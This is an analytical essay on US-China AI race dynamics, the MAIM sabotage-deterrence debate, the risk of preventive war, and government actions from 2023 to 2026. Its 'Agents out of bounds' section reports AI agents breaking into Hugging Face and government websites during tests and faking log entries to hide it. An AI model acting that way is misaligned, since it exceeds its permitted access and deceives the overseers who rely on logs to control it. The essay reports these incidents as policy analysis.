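Suppose the United States is six months ahead and Chinese spies steal its best model two months after it is finished. The American lead in models falls to two months, plus the time China needs to get the stolen copy running. The United States might still have more chips, and so run more copies, and its engineers would know how to improve the model. If AI had made research ten times faster, those two months would bring as much progress as twenty months do today. But China could then steal the next model too. A long lead therefore depends on keeping spies out for good, and AI could help both to protect models and to steal them.

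Copying also means that a country loses less by coming second, so its government has less reason to race. A third country has less reason to build a bomb too, since a lead of a few months might end long before the bomb was ready.

A government could also directly reduce the harm it would suffer from losing the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whoever comes first, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In the worked example at 8% and 15%, cutting the harm from losing from 10 to 2 would make slowing down the best choice even against a racing rival. This would need no treaty or inspectors, but nobody knows whether preparations could reduce the harm that far.

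### Whether China is racing

American politicians often talk as if the race had already begun. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If China is racing too, it could be a mistake for the United States to slow down alone, so evidence about China's aims matters a great deal.

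Most of the public evidence suggests that China has priorities other than beating the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say it does not obviously talk or act as if that were its goal. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who examined the story that China is in such a race and concluded that people and companies linked to the United States had created nearly all of it. Some of them probably believe it, but technology companies also use it to argue against regulation. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. This fits the "AI Plus" plan that China's government published in August 2025, which set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI.

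Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talked in September 2025 about going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Their plans do not prove that the government shares the goal, just as OpenAI's ambitions did not amount to an American state programme. But the Chinese government has a lot of influence over its companies and could adopt their goal quickly.

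Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that neither country was really racing, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies were giving their models away. American policy did not fit an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States loosened its export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

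These signs are useful but limited. A secret state programme would not appear in speeches or published budgets. Releasing free models could also be a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, since they win users abroad and attract outside engineers to improve them. And China has had fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its slower pace may reflect that shortage rather than its intentions. If it gets enough chips, its behaviour will be better evidence of what it wants.

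The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the United States must race because China already is. It is less reassuring about the future, because China could change course if it became convinced that the United States was trying to dominate it. In the version of the worked example where the outcome depends on trust, even a government that wanted to slow down would then have reason to race.

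## Threats to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project

A government that is losing an AI race could try to slow the leader down. It could hack the leader's AI systems or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argues that the threat of such attacks could deter states from rushing to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

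### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would rather disrupt the project than wait to see how it turned out. If the state lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger, and if it kept control, it might be able to dominate the others. A government that expected its project to be disrupted would have less reason to try to build superintelligence. The United States and China would each threaten the other's project, and both would hold back.

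A state might begin with spying and secret interference in a rival's AI training, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack and to allow inspections. They advise against protecting data centres so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation.

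Some writers call such attacks pre-emptive and compare them with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Most would be preventive, because an unfinished AI poses no imminent threat. The comparison also overlooks the important fact that Iran has no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A TIME article making the same case, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that MAIM "will become the default regime", which is easier to defend. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks why governments aren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's projects, beyond restricting chip exports.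 They may be doing so secretly, but a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. More likely, they don't yet believe that anyone is close to dominance.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, has roughly estimated the odds that MAIM will accurately describe events. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down after such an attack. Multiplying the three gives his overall estimate of about 25%.

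| Outcome | Implied odds |
|---|---:|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the steps affect each other. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. But his estimates give about a one-in-six chance of the most dangerous result, a serious attack that fails to make the other side stop.

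### Seeing the project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think both conditions are met today. The biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and lax security at most AI companies helps foreign spies.

Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might make their projects harder to find by spreading training over many sites or hiding it. Even a visible project is difficult to judge, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the AI inside can do. MIRI notes that developers can't predict how good their own next model will be at finding flaws in software, and that they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government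 would have to make the same judgement from whatever information its spies could steal.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that needs inspections to know how far along its rival is can't credibly threaten to attack when the rival crosses a line. It would have to threaten to attack something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, which looks more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason. That is probably true, but the reason need not be a threat of attack. The United States and Russia let inspectors count their warheads under New START because each wanted to limit the other's arsenal.

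MAIM also gives companies a reason to limit their security. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can monitor the work and don't have to resort to missiles. But weaker security would also make theft easier. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, treats theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. That may be reassuring about China stealing an American model, but it doesn't address the danger of a terrorist group stealing one.

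### Where to draw the line

Progress towards superintelligence happens in small steps, so it is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. His example is thousands of AI systems doing this research without human help. He expects such a project to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

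Wildeford and Delaney see a "salami slicing problem", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a war. There are many stages between engineers using AI to write code and an AI that does everything, and the leading companies have already passed some of them.

Abecassis also thinks Hendrycks's line comes too late. If a full recursion took only days or weeks, a rival would have no time to notice it, check the evidence and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, but these are uncertain because nobody has observed a full recursion. A government that needed three months to confirm its suspicions and agree on a response would be in time if the recursion took a year, but too late if it took a month.

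Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. It is unclear how destructive the attack would have to be, but no country has tested this by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot one down, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful.

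In both examples the intruder knows it is doing something hostile, but a company training a better programming model may think it is only improving a product. So a vague line is more likely to cause an accidental crisis over AI research than over cyberattacks, unless the two governments talk often enough to clear up misunderstandings. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend such talks.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of AI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international ban in 2023 whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. An agreed ban would at least set the same line for everyone, whereas under MAIM each government could decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks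 and Khoja accept that inspections could make earlier lines possible, so they disagree with Abecassis less about the best arrangement than about whether threats can bring it about.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Abecassis expects most sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone interferes. Destroying the hardware would do more lasting damage, but he notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

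Suppose an AI project would take twelve months with all its chips, and its speed is proportional to the number of chips. Losing 11% of them at the start would delay it by about a month and a half. To delay it by six months, an attacker would have to destroy a third of the chips at the start, and the owner would have to be unable to replace them. An attacker a year behind would still finish second after that delay.

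In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is limited, and the results of such games depend heavily on their designers' assumptions about what sabotage can do.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A government loses its project whether it gives in to a threat or carries on and is successfully attacked. It may therefore carry on and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a state that finished before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in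 the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. And if it refused all inspections and negotiations, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. These are good reasons to expect a threat to slow a project, but they don't answer Rehman and colleagues' point that a government might lose little by trying. Attacks on nuclear programmes also usually caused delay, and the value of that delay depended on what the attacker did with the time.

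### Keeping the reply limited

If sabotage can't reliably stop a project, the attacker may have to threaten something worse. It would then be moving from deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its plan will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeded. Abecassis expects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to begin as denial and shift gradually towards punishment, with attacks on targets outside AI. Punishment is usually more dangerous because it gives the victim more to avenge.

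Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as saying that the United States might use nuclear weapons even in response to a cyberattack, if it did enough damage. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders believed this, they might wrongly dismiss a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

Better computer security could make the problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. A frightened government would then have fewer ways to show it was serious before launching a strike.

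Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That is correct, but identification still matters after a suspected attack. If a data centre fails during a tense period, its owner might blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

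According to Mazarr, MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. MAD worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to leave their AI projects open to a first strike and to be ready to carry one out. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other with growing suspicion.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Without agreed steps and inspections, they say, frightened governments would be more likely to attack early or by mistake. They are right that governments would be afraid even without MAIM. But governments would be choosing to prepare forces to strike and to leave data centres exposed, and those choices could make an attack more tempting in a crisis. The recommendations for talks and inspections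 are easier to support, since governments could adopt them without threatening sabotage or attack.

### When leaders would choose to attack

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) have studied the same danger without assuming that threats would prevent it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines when AGI might tempt a state to start a preventive war. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes from a later version of their work in his newsletter, Import AI.

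An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AGI arrived gradually, with each country ahead in some fields and behind in others, as Mazarr expects, there would be no obvious moment to attack. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

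Clark (2025) suggests in *Import AI 430* that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack. Keeping quiet doesn't seem a promising alternative, since leaders also hear about AI from companies and their own spies, who may exaggerate.

Before attacking, leaders also have to believe that force would stop their country's decline, and delaying the rival's project by a few months might not be enough. A short delay would be worth more to a country that was close behind and could use the time to catch up, but such a country also has less reason to fear being dominated.

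The third variable is the harm an attack could cause, which between nuclear powers includes nuclear war. Suppose leaders see a 30% chance that a rival's AI will let it dominate them, and think an attack would halve that chance. The attack would then remove 15 percentage points of risk. If they considered nuclear war exactly as bad as domination, an attack would make sense only if the risk of it causing nuclear war were below 15%. If they considered nuclear war twice as bad, the limit would be 7.5%. Overconfidence is especially dangerous because leaders who were certain that they would be dominated, and that an attack would prevent it, might accept a risk of up to 50% even if they considered nuclear war twice as bad.

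Finally, a government that expects to fight its rival in five years may prefer to fight before the rival gets stronger. Delaney argues that if the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan, attacks on AI sites in the American homeland would seem less outlandish than they do in peacetime.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their variables help explain why this is plausible for nuclear powers. An attacker would accept an immediate danger to avoid one that might never come, and the attack might fail. The attacker would also have less drastic options, such as stealing the rival's model or spending more on its own. Leaders therefore have reason to wait, although waiting becomes harder to justify as their fear of domination grows.

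Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A likely reason is that a state with AGI would know the technology worked and could use it to plan and fight the war. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast, perhaps against a stronger enemy. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s ended without such a war, but probably because the United States lacked the means to fight one. If they are right, the danger of war would continue after a state won the race to AGI.

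### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, describes three ways a state can try to avoid an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack.

A government could protect its AI project with stronger buildings, hidden sites or spare capacity. These measures need no cooperation from the rival, but hiding a project can also make the rival more afraid of it. Spare capacity seems safer than secrecy because it makes an attack less useful without concealing what the project is doing. A government can also believably threaten to retaliate for a large missile strike, which everyone would notice. The threat is less believable for a cyberattack or an assassination, because the victim may not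 be able to prove who was responsible.

To reassure rivals, Mueller suggests that states be open about their AI work or agree to share technology. Mazarr would go further and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would give up little by doing so, and the promise might help in a crisis, though he doesn't think promises alone would be enough. Reassuring rivals about the future is harder, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its earlier promises, and Delaney doubts that normal international pressure could then restrain it.

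Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, a plan for avoiding disaster whoever wins the AI race, relies mostly on protection. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. An AI industry that could keep working after an attack would work much like a secure second-strike capability, because a rival would have less to gain by striking first.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has much in common with Rideout. It combines promises of restraint with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and preparation across society for cyberattacks and other dangers. Much of this work remains to be done. A Deloitte survey cited by RAND found that only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

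Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack so that no country dares to seek dominance. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout would instead have projects survive an attack, so that no country gains by launching one. Rideout is the better choice if AI advances gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. If one country could leap far ahead in a few months, resilience might not save the others, and a well-protected project would frighten them more. MAIM is designed for that case, but a sudden leap would also leave little time to detect the project and stop it. MAIM also requires a government to judge correctly when to start a war, which Rideout does not.

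### Nuclear weapons and the choice of target

Nuclear weapons could protect an AI project from a large attack. China and the United States would each take an enormous risk by attacking the other's data centres. The protection is weaker against limited attacks, as Pakistan found when Indian missiles hit its air bases in 2025. Few governments would believe a threat of nuclear war over a spoiled training run. A nuclear power therefore has more to fear from hacking and deniable sabotage than from bombing.

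An attack on a rival's AI project could turn into a nuclear crisis. Delaney notes that AI sites are closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. If it also disrupted military communications, the victim might think a nuclear strike was next. His list of possible Chinese actions includes nuclear strikes on AI sites and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would damage electronics across the country, though he considers these the least likely.

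Russia may have a stronger motive than China to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project because it has little chance of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia also has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, so an agreement between the United States and China would not remove the danger.

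Countries without nuclear weapons would be easier targets. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American companies are helping to build very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A state that wanted to slow an American AI project could attack such places without hitting the United States. The attacker would still have to consider how the United States might respond, but neither Taiwan nor the Emirates has a treaty committing the United States to defend it.

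In the earlier calculation, attacking a country with no bomb and no nuclear-armed protector carries almost no risk of nuclear war, so a rival might think an attack on its AI project worthwhile even with a small chance of success. The threatened government could decide that it needed a bomb or a firmer promise of protection. If it chose the bomb, its enemies would have a second reason to attack before the weapon was finished.

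## What governments did as AI grew stronger, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have competed over AI mainly through spending and trade restrictions, and have tried to limit its dangers mainly with promises. Most of the trade rules are law, but nearly everything the big powers have promised each other about AI is voluntary. There is no public evidence that a government has bombed or crippled a rival's AI project, or that a country without nuclear weapons has started building them because of AI.

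### Chips, money and a call for a Manhattan Project

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and widened the rules a year later. President Biden's last version, in January 2025, would also have capped sales to most other countries. President Trump scrapped it that May. His government had already blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, in April, but that summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

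On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The best chip China could still buy was the H200, which required a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. In KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump says he wants China to get only "older chips". He says he would accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own.

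Chip controls bind American companies, and they are the clearest case of a government acting to slow a rival's AI. Yet Washington has allowed the sale of a powerful chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. That looks more like a trade dispute than a race for survival, because a government convinced that the winner could dictate terms to the loser would be unlikely to make such a deal. Washington may not expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, or it may think that keeping China dependent on American chips is a better way to stay ahead.

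In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. It recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in defence procurement. The recommendation was not binding, and the programmes that followed had other aims. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research by connecting AI to the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. Two of the department's laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design nuclear weapons, so the mission may do more for the existing American arsenal than for a race to AGI. Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, was announced at the White House but relies on private money.

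Other governments also paid for the industry around AI more than for AGI itself. In May 2024 China set up a third state fund for its chip makers, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). In February 2025 the European Commission said it would raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. So far companies have set most of the pace, while governments have supplied money, electricity and trade barriers. The models of the race instead treat the United States and China as two players that each choose a speed.

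Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills introduced in June to preserve human judgement in military AI had not passed by late November.

### Who decides to launch

Britain, France and the United States promised in August 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department included the same promise in a draft declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The version that other countries endorsed that November omitted the nuclear clause. In May 2024 the American official Paul Dean publicly asked China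 and Russia to make the same pledge as the three countries, The Japan Times (2024) reported.

China made at least part of the 2022 pledge in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, read this as echoing the 2022 pledge, but it is narrower. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, and the president ordered one, the Lima statement would be satisfied because a human made the decision. The 2022 pledge also covers the warning and advice that led to the order.

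The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

| Country | Where it made the statement | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT review conference, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
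| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT review conference | Human involvement and judgement have a decisive role in nuclear matters |
| China | Lima statement, 2024, and a white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of all relevant weapons systems |
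| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the UN on military AI | Support for the principle, and a call for all nuclear states to endorse it |

None of these statements is a treaty. The United States also put the principle into law in its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, but only by stating that AI "should not compromise" the need for human action in carrying out a president's orders. Another Congress could repeal the act. In its comment, Pakistan supported a rule for all countries but did not quite make a promise about its own forces.

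Governments give up little by making these pledges, because no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. They would give up more by promising to keep AI out of their early-warning systems or to limit what it may recommend. Su, Wan and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that states had not defined which actions must remain under human control. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. He said nuclear-armed states had held no sustained talks on how to apply the principle they all profess.

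Attempts to write more general rules have gone badly. The 2026 NPT review conference dropped its sentence on human control before the talks collapsed. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, promoted by Mexico, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

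The pledges also have little to do with how many countries get nuclear weapons. They might reduce the risk that existing weapons go off by mistake, which would make owning them slightly less frightening.

### Agents out of bounds

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and faked log entries to cover their tracks. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia later reported that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government website holding health data. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites, and it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, though no government had ordered it to.

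RAND has rehearsed emergencies of this sort in its *Infinite Potential* exercises, in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, cyberattacks hit American infrastructure, and at first nobody knows who or what is behind them. The participants' advice depended largely on who or what they thought was responsible. They leaned towards working with other countries, even China, if AI agents seemed to be acting on their own, but favoured retaliation if a hostile state was attacking. RAND wrote the scenario and the participants had no real power, so the exercise is better evidence of what officials would need to know than of what they would do.

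It took about a week to identify the probable source of the Hugging Face attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A week would have been a long time to go without knowing the source if the target had been a Russian or Chinese military network.

The US government's formal response relied on AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the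 accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton's appointment suggests that the White House sees AI at least partly as a security problem, though it is only a first step.

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned the UN Security Council that AI could put everyone at risk. A briefing creates no obligations, and three of the council's five permanent members have very different ideas about who should regulate AI. China wants the UN to have the central role, Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and Russia has objected to much of the vocabulary other states use.

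In the race models, a shared danger can make rivals more willing to cooperate, and Trump's position did change after the incidents. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." But he had other reasons to soften. KJZZ mentions growing technology outages, which led him to replace the White House cyber director, and midterm voters who opposed unlimited data centre construction. He also wanted good relations with Xi for trade. He told a reporter after the trip that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

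### The dialogue with China

On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue with China about AI, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name they use for the technology. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two governments would discuss risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

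Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States wants the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and to let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China is ready to keep talking to the United States, but he also wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

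The incident channel resembles the nuclear hotline of 1963. When the two sides announced it, they had not set a starting date or said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

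This could be the most useful part of the arrangement. It would not require either country to open its laboratories to inspectors, so it avoids the trouble that Vaynman and Volpe expect for AI treaties. It would also help with the problem in RAND's exercise, provided each government believed the other. Xi would need to trust an American president a good deal to believe that a runaway commercial AI had attacked a Chinese network.

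The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI talks. It counted the September talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, as the first round, although officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. A confirmed date does not show that the round took place or achieved anything. Experts who spoke to VOA beforehand expected little more than an exchange of views on risk.

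The dialogue's stated subjects did not include nuclear weapons. Finance and trade officials run it, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of talks on economic matters. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi did discuss both AI and nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.

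It is unclear exactly what was agreed. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version covers every decision, down to a drone choosing its target, while the last would allow AI to run an operation once a human had started it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control.

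The 2024 Lima sentence was narrower than the new understanding but firmer, because it concerned a specific decision and both governments published it. Bessent insisted that the new understanding had nothing to do with competition and said the United States must stay ahead. He also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

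### A separate nuclear track

Later on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin pledged to hold a separate dialogue on nuclear risks. The other main points of their statement concerned UN reform, fuel production and the International Criminal Court, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times reported that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement.

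There were small signs of movement. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's long-standing condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss limits. The condition probably still stands, though, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries.

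The last formal American-Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and China declined to follow it up because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks have so far continued despite new chip restrictions announced in the week of a summit, perhaps partly because they require less of the two governments. If the nuclear and AI talks stay separate, neither will address the fear that AI could reveal the locations of submarines and missile trucks. The AI race is most likely to affect the size of arsenals through that fear.

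### Russia, Europe and everyone else

Russia has nuclear parity with the United States but nothing close to parity in AI. Trump said in November that China was second in AI and suggested that no other country was close. Russia accepts human control of weapons as an important constraint, but in a comment to the UN in December 2024 it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is partly fair, since other governments can't agree on what the phrases mean either. Leaving them out also lets Russia decide how much AI to use in its own forces. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position might attack out of despair, but Russia's public behaviour so far looks more like an effort to avoid restrictions and keep a say in international talks.

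The European Union has gone furthest in legislating on AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. This is roughly the kind of domestic system that Triolo says an incident channel needs. But the act does not cover military uses, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of its rules for other high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The Council of Europe, a separate body, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security.

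Britain tests advanced models at its AI Security Institute, mostly by agreement with the companies. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Britain and France have been more active on nuclear weapons. Both helped write the 2022 pledge, probably because they already had arsenals it could cover.

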